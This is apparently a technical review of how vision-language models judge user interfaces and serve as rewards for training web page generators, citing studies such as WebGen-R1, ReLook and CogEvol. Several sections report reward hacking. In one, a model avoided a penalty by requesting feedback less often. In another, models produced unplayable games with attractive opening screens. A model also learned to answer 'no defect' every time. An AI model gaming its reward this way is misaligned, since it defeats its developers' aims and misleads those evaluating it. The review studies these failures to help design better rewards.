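A developer can also ask a model to predict how people would rate a screen, instead of asking it to list faults. In *MLLM as a UI Judge*, Luera, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers rate nine statements, such as "The UI looks easy to use", on a scale from 1 to 7, and compared the ratings with answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 11B, all released in 2024.

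Between 72% and 77% of the models' scores were within one point of people's, but this is a weak test. People's average ratings for all nine statements lay between 5.8 and 6.4, so a program that always answered 6 would also have come close. Comparing pairs of screens is more informative, and the table shows how often each model chose the screen that people had rated higher.

| Quality | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 |
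| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ease of use | 47% | 51% | 52% |
| Clarity | 55% | 55% | 52% |
| Trustworthiness | 62% | 59% | 56% |
| Aesthetic pleasure | 69% | 64% | 52% |
| Interest | 78% | 75% | 52% |
| All nine qualities | 60% | 60% | 53% |

Accuracy depended heavily on how differently people had rated the two screens. It was barely above 50% when the ratings were close, but about 90% for GPT-4o and 93% for Claude when they differed most. This may partly explain the poor result on ease of use. Most of the screens were professional designs, and the average ease-of-use rating was nearly the same for all three types of screen in the study (6.20 to 6.21), so there was little difference to predict.

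Using these judgements as a reward could introduce a bias towards engagement that the other labels mostly lack. Luera and colleagues define an interesting interface as one that catches a user's attention and keeps it. If a developer averaged a model's judgements on all nine qualities, those on ease of use would add mostly noise, so the average would track interest much more reliably than ease of use. A generator could then raise the average for a gas company's payment page with larger pictures and bolder headlines, without making the bill easier to pay.

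### Training a small model on specific faults

*Reasoning for Mobile User Experience with Multimodal LLMs* (Mao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the task to eight faults that had annoyed users of real apps. Its benchmark, UXBench, has 2,000 multiple-choice questions about phone screens. The faults include a text bubble covering a button, a pop-up with no way to close it, several pop-ups open at once, and a service name or description that doesn't match what the page offers. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted users' complaints into these categories, and four user-experience researchers checked the labels.

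The team also trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct answer. This raised its UXBench score from 0.525 to 0.796, compared with 0.655 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet (September 2025) and about 0.40 for guessing.

Training improved accuracy most on faults that are visible as shapes on the screen. Accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.94 on stacked pop-ups and from 0.49 to 0.88 on covered buttons, but only from 0.65 to 0.76 on descriptions that didn't match a service's function. The result shows that a small specialised model can check for known faults. It doesn't show that the model is better than Claude at judging interfaces in general, because the model was trained on thousands of screens for these eight tasks and Claude was not. Companies might also use several of these faults, such as a pop-up with no close button, to raise sign-ups, so a reward that penalised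 these faults would counteract a bias towards engagement.

Most of the screens in an early training run had no defect, and the model learned to answer "no defect" every time, which gave it 40% accuracy. Mao and colleagues fixed this by removing the defect-free screens on which the untrained model answered consistently and adding varied copies of the defective screens.

### Models of late 2026

Newer models are much stronger in general, but they still report many faults that do not exist. *ScreenProof* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked models to draw a box around anything wrong on 2,765 phone screenshots, 607 of which were clean. In the rest, a program had introduced a fault by changing the page's code, so the fault's exact location was known. A finding counted only if its box closely matched the fault's true location.

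| Judge | Clean real screens flagged | Clean generated pages flagged | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18% | 18% | 0.37 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38% | 36% | 0.30 |
| ProofJudge (trained, 9 billion parameters) | 2% | 9% | 0.48 |

The five leading general models flagged between 18% and 62% of clean real screens and between 18% and 82% of clean generated ones. Some pages labeled clean did have faults. One of the researchers checked 481 test items by hand and found 85 with wrong labels, but excluding them changed no F1 score by more than 0.01.

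The models answered at least 28 of 31 questions about design principles correctly, but when one icon on a page came from a different icon set, they found it in only 5% to 19% of cases. ProofJudge, which Sun and colleagues trained on pages with planted faults, reports faults only when it is confident that the page has at least one. It raises far fewer false alarms than the general models, but it finds only 25% of the elements that clash with the style of their page, compared with 41% for Gemini 4 Argon.

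AUV-Bench, the test of web page appearance from September 2026, also included a diagnosis task. A model had to pick the damaged version of a page, name every type of damage and mark every damaged region without adding others. The best of 12 models did all three in 24.7% of cases. Deng and colleagues also asked the models to repair the pages, and found that a correct diagnosis did not reliably go with a successful repair. Passing a judge's findings to a generator as instructions may therefore improve a page less than the accuracy of the findings suggests.

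Language models seem more reliable when they compare designs overall. In *FigmaEval* (2026), three vision-language models scored designs against a rubric, and their average scores agreed with professional designers on 76.6% of pairs. Averaging over many criteria and several judges can cancel some individual errors. The designs also came from generators of very different ability, with average layout scores from 55% to 88%, which makes many pairs easier to judge than pairs from a single generator.

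### Why a count of faults is a poor reward

To train a generator on a list of findings, a developer has to turn it into a number. With Nielsen's severities, the obvious choice is

reward = −(sum of the severities of all findings),

or, more simply, minus the number of findings.

Recall ignores false alarms, so a judge that flagged everything on every screen could reach 100% and still be unsuitable as a design objective. GPT-3.5 behaved somewhat like this when Duan and colleagues tried it in their Figma plugin. It listed 228 violations on the 12 mock-ups, often by applying one guideline to every element of the same type, and 23 of them were helpful. Training a judge for recall alone would encourage such lists.

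A generator rewarded for a low count would then learn to avoid whatever the judge objects to. Suppose a page has n elements, of which t are faulty. If the judge finds a share R of the faulty elements and wrongly flags a share F of the sound ones, then

expected findings = R·t + F·(n − t).

The second term grows with the size of the page. In an invented example, a judge with R = 0.4 and F = 0.05 evaluates two pages for paying a gas bill, one complete and one stripped down.

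| | Complete page | Sparse page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elements | 40 | 8 |
| Faulty elements | 2 | 3 |
| Expected findings | 2.7 | 1.45 |
| Findings of a perfect judge | 2 | 3 |

The sparse page scores better despite having more faults, because it gives the judge fewer chances to raise a false alarm. Even a perfect judge would prefer a sparse page with one faulty element to the complete page with two. If the sparse page leaves out the due date, the omission is not counted because there is no element to flag. Dividing the number of flagged elements by the total number of elements would remove this advantage, but the generator could then improve its score by adding harmless filler.

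Acting on false alarms can also remove useful features. On one mock-up, GPT-4 flagged the line under one tab for being thicker than the line under the other. The thicker line showed which tab was open, so a generator that made the lines equally thick would make the page harder to use.

Researchers have measured false alarms in models from 2024 and late 2026. They have also measured the fall in accuracy as designs improve, although people revised those designs and GPT-4 judged them. The drift towards sparse pages and the loss of useful cues are inferences, because none of these teams trained a generator to minimise the number of findings.

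Like the tappability mismatch score, the count needs a separate check that nothing is missing from the page. A developer can also run the judge on clean pages first to see which complaints to ignore. The results from AUV-Bench favoured direct comparisons over separate scores. *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark*, a study of images in general, also supports direct comparisons, since rankings derived from eight experts' scores agreed poorly with the same experts' direct comparisons.

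These precautions don't help with faults that a screenshot cannot show. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* that models judging written answers about an image often prefer a plausible answer to one that matches the image. A model judging interfaces might similarly accept a page that displays "Payment received", whereas an agent could check whether the payment button worked by trying to pay.

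## Designer feedback as the reward for a UI generator

Language models can imitate designers' written critiques, but designers can also mark up a screen or fix it. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues collected this kind of feedback from 21 designers, used it to train generators, and had people compare the resulting pages. They also trained one generator with UIClip as the only reward, an experiment UIClip's developers had proposed.

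### Four kinds of feedback

The designers worked at a large technology company and had between 2 and more than 30 years of professional experience. They judged pages written by Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open model for writing code. Each designer spent ten and a half minutes on each of four tasks:

- ranking, in which they picked the better of two pages for the same description
- commenting, in which they typed a list of criticisms of one page
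- sketching, in which they drew boxes or points on a page and attached a comment to each
- revising, in which they edited the page in Sketch, a design program

Only ranking produces preference pairs directly. For comments, the team gave Qwen2.5-Coder the page's code and the designer's list of comments, asked it to rewrite the page, and marked the new version as better than the original. They treated sketches the same way, but first matched each comment to the page element that overlapped most with the drawn box. Revisions needed no rewriting, because the team could mark the edited design as better than the original.

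Six members of the research team, all experts in human-computer interaction, then chose the better-designed page in each pair from a sample. They did not know which page the data marked as better or what kind of feedback that label was based on.

| Feedback | Pairs | Designer time per pair | Researchers' agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking | 1,063 | 12 seconds | 49.2% |
| Comments | 152 | 1.5 minutes | 57.3% |
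| Sketches | 181 | 1.2 minutes | 63.6% |
| Revisions | 64 | 3.4 minutes | 76.1% |

The researchers made 695 choices. If these were spread evenly over the four kinds, each percentage has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. Revisions are clearly ahead, but the order of comments and sketches is less certain.

Sketches may have worked better than comments because the language model could carry out sketches more easily. Comments on sketches were about half as long as typed comments and usually concerned one region, such as text that should be larger. Typed comments were more often about a problem with the whole screen, such as its information hierarchy, and left the model to work out what to change.

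### Why the rankings were so noisy

At 49.2% agreement, a designer's ranking gave essentially no information about which page a researcher would prefer. One reason is that UIClip had already filtered out the weakest pages, which removed many of the easy comparisons. On the unfiltered pairs in DesignPref, two designers agreed 62.4% of the time. The instructions may also have contributed, because when both pages were poor, designers had to pick the better starting point for repairs, which is not always the better design.

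Many of the designers' preferences are also weak. Peng and colleagues let designers say whether one page was "better" or "much better" than another, and they chose "much better" in only 24% of judgements. A plain ranking records slight and strong preferences the same way. The personalized versions of UIClip reached about 60% accuracy when trained to separate scores more widely for "much better" pairs, and about 57% without this distinction.

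The noise also depends on the question designers are asked. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences about AI-generated graphics, the average rank correlation between two designers was 0.22 on how well the typography followed the description and 0.10 on colour harmony.

Wu, Swearngin and colleagues argue that revisions avoid much of this conflict. On a checkout page where the total is hard to find, one designer might highlight the total with colour and another might move it to an emptier part of the page. These revisions don't contradict each other, since both improve on the original. In a ranking, the same designers would have to choose between two generated pages that might both hide the total. The agreement figures for revisions and rankings also measure somewhat different things, because it is easier to agree that a deliberate repair improved a page than on which of two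 unrelated designs is better.

### Trading quantity against quality

The designers spent the same total time on each kind of feedback, about 3 hours and 40 minutes, so the comparison asks how best to use a fixed amount of their time. A rough calculation shows how far quality can outweigh quantity. Suppose that one page in every pair really is better, and that the label and the researcher each identify it with probability p, independently. They then agree with probability

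a = p² + (1 − p)², so 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)².

If each designer's label is correct with probability p, the number of labels needed to learn a given preference grows roughly in proportion to 1/(2p − 1)². If two designers make errors independently and agree on a fraction a of pairs, then 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)², so n labeled pairs are worth about n(2a − 1) pairs with perfect labels.

| Feedback | Implied p | Pairs | Equivalent perfect pairs |
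| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking | 50% | 1,063 | 0 |
| Comments | 69% | 152 | 22 |
| Sketches | 76% | 181 | 49 |
| Revisions | 86% | 64 | 33 |

By this estimate, sketches should be the most useful, followed by revisions. However, the figure for rankings is very sensitive to error. If the true agreement were 53%, which is well within the margin of error, the 1,063 rankings would be worth 64 perfect pairs, more than the sketches.

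### Training the reward model

The team trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback. Every one started from a version of UIClip that had learned from no human preferences, and only its last layer could change. If s⁺ is the score of the preferred page and s⁻ that of the other page, the loss was

loss = max(0, s⁻ − s⁺ + m),

with a margin m of 0.01. If the preferred page scores 0.300 and the other 0.296, the loss is 0.006. Once the lead reaches 0.01, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. UIClip's original loss, by contrast, always rewards a wider lead.

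The designers had seen only the eight of every 32 candidates that UIClip scored highest, so their feedback included few really bad pages. To add more, the team drew extra pairs from all 32 candidates and had UIClip label them. These made up about half of the pairs used in training. Training ran for 100 steps of 32 pairs, so designers' pairs were used about 1,600 times. Each sketch pair came up about nine times and each revision about 25 times.

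To score a page, the team combined its matches with three texts:

score = match with "well-designed" − 0.45 × match with "poor design" − 0.05 × match with "empty screen".

The first two texts also include the description of the page. The third guards against blank or overly simple pages, which could otherwise be an easy way to avoid visible faults, and has a small weight. The team chose the weights by trial and error on a few screenshots.

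### From scores to a better generator

Next, the generator wrote 32 pages for each of about 11,600 descriptions. A browser rendered the pages with pictures from an image generator, and the reward model scored the screenshots. For each description, the team marked the highest-scoring page as chosen and another page, picked at random, as rejected.

They took this pairing from *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), which used it for chatbot answers. Tunstall and colleagues labelled a random answer as the rejected one, instead of the worst answer, to encourage variety and make the comparison harder.

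Taking the best of 32 also makes the labels more reliable than the reward model's accuracy on random pairs suggests. Under the normal assumptions used earlier for best-of-n selection, the chosen page would be truly better than the rejected one about 60% of the time if the reward model is right on 55% of random pairs, and about 80% of the time if it is right on 68%. This helps with random errors but not with a consistent preference for the wrong kind of page, which would affect the chosen pages throughout the data.

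The team then fine-tuned the generator with ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, a method that Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, developed for language models in general. Let P be the average probability, strictly the geometric mean, that the generator assigns to each successive piece of a page's code. The odds are P / (1 − P), and the loss is

loss = −ln P(chosen) + λ · ln(1 + odds(rejected) / odds(chosen)).

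The first term is ordinary fine-tuning, which makes the chosen page more probable. The second falls as the chosen page becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, and λ sets its weight. If P is 0.80 for the chosen page and 0.75 for the rejected one, their odds are 4 and 3, and the second term is 0.56 before weighting. Raising P for the chosen page to 0.85 lowers the term to 0.42.

Hong and colleagues showed why the second term is needed. When they fine-tuned a small language model on chosen answers alone, the rejected answers also became more probable. The same would probably happen with web pages, since two pages for the same description can share much of their code. Hong and colleagues used a λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, while Wu, Swearngin and colleagues used 1, which puts more weight on the comparison. ORPO also doesn't need the frozen second copy of the model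 that some other methods use, which saves a useful amount of memory with 32 billion parameters.

The generator trained on these pairs once. All the pages were generated before training began, so training could not reward new kinds of page that emerged during it. This leaves less room for over-optimisation than repeated rounds of reinforcement learning, but it also limits what the designers could teach. Their revised pages trained only the reward model. The generator trained on its own pages, so it could mainly become more likely to produce pages like its existing best ones.

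### What the judges preferred

The same six researchers judged the results. They compared screenshots from two generators at a time, for 210 new descriptions, without knowing which generator had made which page. The first study had six generators and 405 comparisons. The team turned the choices into ratings on a scale centred near 1,000, where a lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of

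1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Training with UIClip alone as the reward improved on the untrained generator, even though UIClip had learned from damaged pages rather than from designers. The generator trained on sketches was rated highest, and the one trained on revisions also beat the untrained generator. Training on comments or rankings brought no improvement, and the generator trained on rankings was rated lowest. Its reward model had started from UIClip, so training on the 1,063 rankings seems to have removed the benefit UIClip provided alone.

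Each generator was in about 135 comparisons. For a win rate near 50%, that gives a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points, or roughly 60 rating points. Each pair of generators was compared only about 27 times, which gives a margin of about 19 percentage points. The study is therefore weak evidence that sketches are better than revisions. The team suggests that sketches did better because there were almost three times as many of them, which fits the rough calculation above. Another possible reason is that the revision pairs were previews from the Sketch program, whereas the reward model later scored browser screenshots.

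Qwen2.5-Coder rewrote the page for both sketches and comments, so the reward model might have learned to recognise rewritten pages instead of good ones. The poor result for comments is evidence against this, because the rewriting process was nearly the same.

In a second study, the team used the reward model trained on 181 sketches to train two other generators, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder and the newer, 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, and both improved. The judges preferred the trained Qwen3-Coder to GPT-5, which was one of the strongest models available at the time but several generations old by late 2026. All models were limited to 4,096 tokens per page, which may have hurt any that tended to write longer code.

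This result took little of the designers' time, less than four hours, but switching to a newer base model contributed more to it than their feedback did. Qwen3-Coder was already significantly better before training than Qwen2.5-Coder 32B was after training on sketches.

### How far the result carries

The biggest problem is that the same six researchers measured agreement with the designers and decided which generator was best, so the two results are not independent. If the designers' rankings reflected a consistent taste that the researchers did not share, a generator that learned this taste perfectly would look no better to the researchers than an untrained one. Hiding the generators' names prevents favouritism but doesn't solve this problem. The study therefore can't fully separate noise in the rankings from a real difference in taste, and a panel of outside designers would be a better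 test.

UIClip's influence is also hard to remove. It selected the pages the designers saw, served as the starting point for the reward models and labelled about half of their training pairs. If UIClip underrates a good but unusual layout, few designers will see that layout, and the pairs UIClip labels will train the reward models to underrate it too. Collecting more designer feedback in the same way would not correct the error.

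The evidence on other generators is limited to the Qwen family. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues note that the three models' pages look quite different, but acknowledge that relying on one family may overstate how well the method generalises.

A developer could catch a bad reward model before training a generator with it. Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, require every candidate signal to pass four tests:

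- It agrees with experts on at least 85% of the pairs where it registers a clear difference.
- In at least 90% of cases, it falls when a program introduces a fault and recovers after the repair.
- It prefers a page built to trick it over one that experts prefer in at most 20% of cases.
- It gives consistent results at least 90% of the time when repeated.

Only 7 of 16 measures computed from the rendered page and 6 of 10 rubric dimensions passed. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the signals that passed won 60% of blinded expert comparisons against its starting version, though its pages for different requests became slightly more alike. The first test would probably have ruled out the reward model trained on rankings, using a few hundred expert comparisons.

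All of the evidence from Wu, Swearngin and colleagues concerns how pages look. The instructions to the generator forbade JavaScript, which makes most web pages interactive, and asked for a mock-up resembling an award-winning iPhone app. Neither the reward model nor the judges could therefore check whether a page worked. The reward model also inherits UIClip's small input images. If a designer commented that a due date was hard to find, the reward model received only two shrunken screenshots, from before and after the change, without the comment.

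These labels don't favour engagement, because the designers were trying to improve the screens and had no sales targets. They could even have objected to a faint "cancel" link, although the reward model might not have been able to detect the repair. When asked what other feedback they use at work, the designers mentioned usability studies and engagement metrics, both of which Wu, Swearngin and colleagues see as possible sources of training data. Usability studies would add the evidence about use that screenshots lack, but engagement metrics would introduce the bias that this dataset avoids.

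## WebGen-R1: training against a vision model's opinion of the screenshot

Wu, Swearngin and colleagues trained their generators on pages made in advance. *WebGen-R1* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning instead, so its model wrote new websites throughout training. Most of the reward comes from a general vision-language model's rating of screenshots.

### From a request to a reward

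The generator is the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. It receives a request for a whole website, for example a clinic's site with pages for services and contact details, in light cyan and cadet blue. A fixed template supplies the build settings and the basic structure, and the model writes the pages and components that go into it. A program then processes each site in four steps:

1. It checks that the required files and commands are present and follow the template's rules.
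2. It installs the libraries the site needs, builds the site and starts it on a local server.
3. A browser takes screenshots of the pages and records any error messages.
4. GPT-4o receives the screenshots and the request, and grades the site from 0 to 5.

A site that fails either of the first two steps earns 0. For the others,

reward = appearance + 0.1 × error-free + 0.1 × format.

"Appearance" is GPT-4o's grade. "Error-free" is 1 if the site produced no error messages and 0 otherwise. "Format" is 1 if the model wrote its plan between the required markers before the code.

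GPT-4o's instructions cover correct rendering, relevant content, a balanced layout and a modern, beautiful style. GPT-4o must also judge whether elements such as search bars are functional, although a screenshot can only show that a search bar is there. The error check helps little here, because a button with no code behind it produces no error message. Jiang and colleagues considered having an agent click through every site during training, but judged it too slow, expensive and unreliable.

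The weights make appearance dominant. Suppose two sites both have the correct format.

| Site | Appearance | Error-free | Format | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 3.7 |
| B | 3.7 | 0 | 1 | 3.8 |

Site B wins even if its error stops customers from paying their gas bill. The instructions describe only whole grades, so if GPT-4o follows them, a site with errors wins whenever its grade is one step higher. *WebVibe* (2026) describes a more balanced reward, in which tests of navigation and controls count for half.

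Raising the weight on the error check would not solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Higher weights generally made the sites look worse and render less often, and often made fewer functions work. One possible reason is that the easiest way to avoid errors is to write less of the code that could cause them. A better measure of function seems to help more. *WebGrader* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that a reward based on testing interactions beat one based on appearance and scripts by 7.88 percentage points on function.

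The reward doesn't include clicks or sales, so it has no direct bias towards engagement. However, GPT-4o's instructions reserve the top grade for designs that are "cutting-edge, beautiful, and memorable", even though a page for paying a gas bill doesn't need to be memorable.

### Comparing sites for the same request

Jiang and colleagues trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that scores each output against others for the same request. The model writes a group of sites, 16 in the main experiment, and each site's advantage is

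advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training raises the probability of the code for sites with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. A simplified group of four sites, all with the correct format, shows how this works.

| Site | Appearance | Errors | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | Yes | 4.1 | +0.97 |
| 2 | 3 | No | 3.2 | +0.39 |
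| 3 | 3 | Yes | 3.1 | +0.32 |
| 4 | Does not build | – | 0 | −1.68 |

The mean is 2.6 and the standard deviation is 1.55. In this group, training mostly discourages the site that doesn't build, and the errors in site 1 have little effect. Every piece of a site's code receives the same advantage, so training also reinforces the faulty code in site 1.

Older methods often train a second network to predict the reward, then compare each result's actual reward with the prediction. Rewards for websites are hard to predict because one small syntax error can turn a 4 into a 0. GRPO instead compares each reward with the group's mean, so it doesn't need a second network. It also limits how far one update can move the model and penalizes drift from the starting model.

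Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in advantage. Suppose all four sites build and GPT-4o gives each a 4, but only two are free of errors. The rewards are 4.2, 4.2, 4.1 and 4.1, and the tenth of a point for error-free code alone produces advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. *GDB-Reward* (2026), a study of rewards for graphic design, notes that under GRPO the order within a group matters more than the scale of the individual terms.

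AUV-Bench showed that vision-language models often give the same grade to pages of different quality, so the error check may have more influence than its weight suggests. GRPO also amplifies chance differences between grades. If three of four equally good sites get a 4 and the last gets a 3, GRPO pushes the model away from the last one as strongly as if it were worse.

### Better rendering, better looks, some working functions

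The model first learned from 600 example websites written by GPT-4.1, then trained for 400 steps of reinforcement learning with the reward. Jiang and colleagues tested it on WebGen-Bench, which has 101 website requests and 647 checks. The WebVoyager agent carried out the checks by clicking, typing and scrolling.

| Model | Appearance (0 to 5) | Working functions | Valid rendering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
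| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, untrained | 2.73 | 1.59% | 30.56% |
| WebGen-R1 7B | 3.94 | 29.21% | 95.89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 3.67 | 30.25% | 42.86% |
| GPT-5 | 3.34 | 46.53% | 90.43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.90 | 57.72% | 84.00% |

This is a large improvement for such a small model, although the models it was compared with date from 2024 and 2025. WebGen-R1 leads on appearance and rendering, the two qualities its reward measured most directly. Its rate on function is about half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

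Some of WebGen-Bench's checks concern design, such as whether the background has the requested colour. The gap is wider on the checks that test whether an operation works. WebGen-R1 passed 54.92% of the design checks but only 15.90% of the operation checks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 62.86% and 46.48%, respectively.

The 600 examples also contributed about two thirds of the improvement in function, since a model trained on them alone reached 20.08%. The rendering rate was 30.69% after training on the examples alone and 26.82% after reinforcement learning alone, but 95.89% after both. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the examples teach the model how a site is structured and that the reward then refines it.

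Increasing the group size from two sites to 32 also raised function from 22.39% to 34.79%, but it required generating many more sites.

### The same judge in training and testing

GPT-4o graded appearance both during training and in the final test. If it overrated large colour gradients by 0.3 points, for example, training would make gradients more common in WebGen-R1's sites and so raise their test scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's sites would benefit only when they happened to contain gradients. WebGen-R1's lead of 0.04 over Claude is therefore no evidence that people would find its sites more attractive.

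Jiang and colleagues also tested the model on 119 requests from WebDev Arena, a public site where people vote on generated websites. The model again scored higher on appearance than GPT-5 and other strong models. These requests were new to it, but GPT-4o still judged the results.

The other two results depend less on GPT-4o's aesthetic ratings. Whether a site renders is a matter of fact. GPT-4o did control the agent that tested whether the sites' functions worked, but the reward included no such tests, so the trained model had little opportunity to learn the agent's weaknesses.

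To check the reward against human judgment, Jiang and colleagues asked three experienced front-end developers to rate 101 generated websites for functionality and visual appeal. Their combined ratings correlated with the reward model's scores at r = 0.762. With 101 sites, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.67 to 0.83, so GPT-4o's grades clearly contain information about quality.

The paper doesn't state which model made the 101 sites in this check or how far the developers agreed with one another. If the sites came from models not trained on GPT-4o's scores, the correlation might not hold for sites from a model that was. The sites also appear to come from 101 different requests, whereas GRPO compares sites for the same request, which are probably more alike.

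A correlation of 0.762 means the judge's grades share 58% of their variance with the developers' ratings. If the sites in a group varied half as much in quality and the judge's errors stayed the same size, the share would fall to about 26% and the correlation to about 0.51. A better test would have people compare several sites that the trained model generated for the same request.

### ReLook: no reward without a valid screenshot

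*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to revise their own pages. The generator writes a page, a browser takes three screenshots about a second apart, and a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scores the page and suggests changes. The generator can then revise it. The judge sees the code as well as the screenshots and might reward plausible code that doesn't run, so a page gets zero reward if any required screenshot is invalid. The share of valid pages rose from about 40% to about 80% during training.

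The researchers added the parts of the method one at a time to Qwen2.5 7B and tested each version on 300 tasks.

| Training | Score (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 21.59 |
| Screenshot reward | 24.89 |
| Also zero reward for invalid screenshots | 25.84 |
| Also accepting only revisions that score higher | 27.88 |

Li and colleagues adopted the last rule after an earlier one failed. Some revisions made pages worse, so they first penalised any revision that scored below the previous version. The model learned to avoid the penalty by asking for feedback less often. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Under the new rule, the model can try up to ten times to beat its best score so far, and training keeps only the attempts that do. This stopped the avoidance, but the judge scores each revision only once, so a revision it happens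 to overrate can still pass.

The final figure also includes help from the judge during the test. When the trained model revised its pages without that help, it scored 25.44, only slightly above the version with the plain screenshot reward, but it took 18 seconds per page instead of 123.

ReLook's evaluation is more convincing than WebGen-R1's because a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned the test scores. Two vision-language models can still share a preference, so human judgements help. Five people compared pages from the trained and untrained models on 100 tasks. By majority vote, the trained model's page was better on 50, equal on 30 and worse on 20. This is clear evidence of improvement, but the comparison covers only the end of training.

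The plain screenshot reward produced better-looking pages, but they did not always work better. On a separate benchmark, the share of unit tests passed fell from 65.00% to 63.25% for Qwen2.5 7B and rose from 57.50% to 61.75% for Llama 3.1 8B.

### AesCoder: a small weight on interaction

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, included some use of the page in the reward for their AesCoder models:

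reward = 0.1 × valid code + 0.8 × static appearance + 0.1 × interaction.

GPT-5 scores a screenshot of the full page for static appearance. An agent based on GPT-4o then tries up to three interactions, starting with the most important, and counts how many get the right response. Xiao and colleagues set the limit this low because such agents often failed. The agent's failures count against the page, so some working pages lose points.

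WebGen-R1, like the work of Jiang and colleagues, trains on examples first and then uses GRPO. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The static score is out of 100, and the interaction score is the average number of successful interactions.

| Training | Static appearance | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.26 | 0.67 |
| Examples only | 78.13 | 0.62 |
| Examples, then a reward for code read as text | 79.03 | 0.71 |
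| Examples, then the full reward | 81.92 | 1.04 |

The full reward was clearly better than having a model grade the code as text. But the text-only version lacked the screenshots, the interaction tests and the check for valid code, so the comparison can't show how much the interaction term contributed. Measuring that would have required removing only the interaction term from the full reward.

GPT-5 scored static appearance in both training and the benchmark. AesCoder 4B scored slightly higher than GPT-5 (81.03) and Claude Sonnet 4 (81.05). Human comparisons on 100 test cases offer some support for this ranking. People preferred AesCoder to two open models of about 30 billion parameters more than 55% of the time, and to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 about half the time. The margin of error for a sample this size is roughly 10 percentage points, so AesCoder may be somewhat better or worse than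 any of the four.

Xiao and colleagues report a steadily rising reward and no reward hacking. A rising reward doesn't rule out hacking, since hacking also raises the reward.

A reward doesn't need to depend on a judge's opinion if there is a page to copy. In *WebRenderBench*, Lai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained models to turn a screenshot into code and measured how closely the positions, alignment and styles of the elements matched the original page. This doesn't work for requests for a new design, because there is no original page to compare against.

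### When the score rises and quality falls

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from written answers. Collecting human ratings throughout training would have been expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* a large reward model took the place of people. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and a language model then trained against one of the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and fell. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed the curve

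true score = d × (α − β ln d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the one it started from, so it measures how far training has moved the model. A larger α means faster improvement at first, and a larger β means that the improvement ends sooner. The curve peaks where its slope, α − β ln d − β, is zero, which gives

d = e^(α/β − 1).

If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the true score peaks at a distance of about 4.5 and returns to its starting level by about 12.2. The turning point is not visible in the smaller model's score. Larger reward models and more data to train them raised the peak. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, like the one in GRPO, did not raise the true score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early.

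Training image generators has produced similar failures. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested rewards for beauty, human preference and matching the description. All led to images with unrealistic artefacts that still scored highly. Adding a reward that penalised artefacts reduced the problem.

The clearest case for interfaces comes from *CogEvol* (2026), a report on models that write slides and interactive pages for school lessons. The team's first reward for interactive pages judged only still images and content, and the models learned to produce unplayable games with attractive opening screens. The team then added a program that operates each page and retrained the models. The table shows the game scores on a scale from 0 to 100, all from the corrected scoring.

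| Model | Before training on pages | After the first reward | After the corrected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion parameters | 48.0 | 37.3 | 54.5 |
| 27 billion parameters | 54.6 | 18.8 | 57.6 |

The larger model lost 36 points on games, compared with less than 10 under the old scoring. Its other pages improved about as much as they did for the model trained with the corrected reward, so an average over all page types would have hidden most of the loss on games. The models in the last column have an advantage because they were trained on the same scoring used to test them, but that can't explain why training with the first reward lowered game scores below their starting level.

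A screenshot reward damaged games in CogEvol, while in WebGen-R1 the share of working functions rose from 20% to 29% during reinforcement learning. The starting points probably explain much of the difference. Most of WebGen-R1's early sites did not render at all, and fixing that improves both looks and function. Once nearly every page renders, a model can gain more reward by improving looks, and function may no longer improve with them. If so, training WebGen-R1 for longer, or starting from a stronger model, would be riskier than the published results suggest.

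Conversely, training for function can make pages look worse. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model mainly for how its pages behaved in use. On a benchmark of small games, its function score rose from 56.1 to 60.5, but its appearance score fell from 81.5 to 71.3. The judge missed this decline even though it also saw screenshots. *WebUIProof* (2026) similarly reports that using interaction tests as the only reward produces functional but minimal interfaces.

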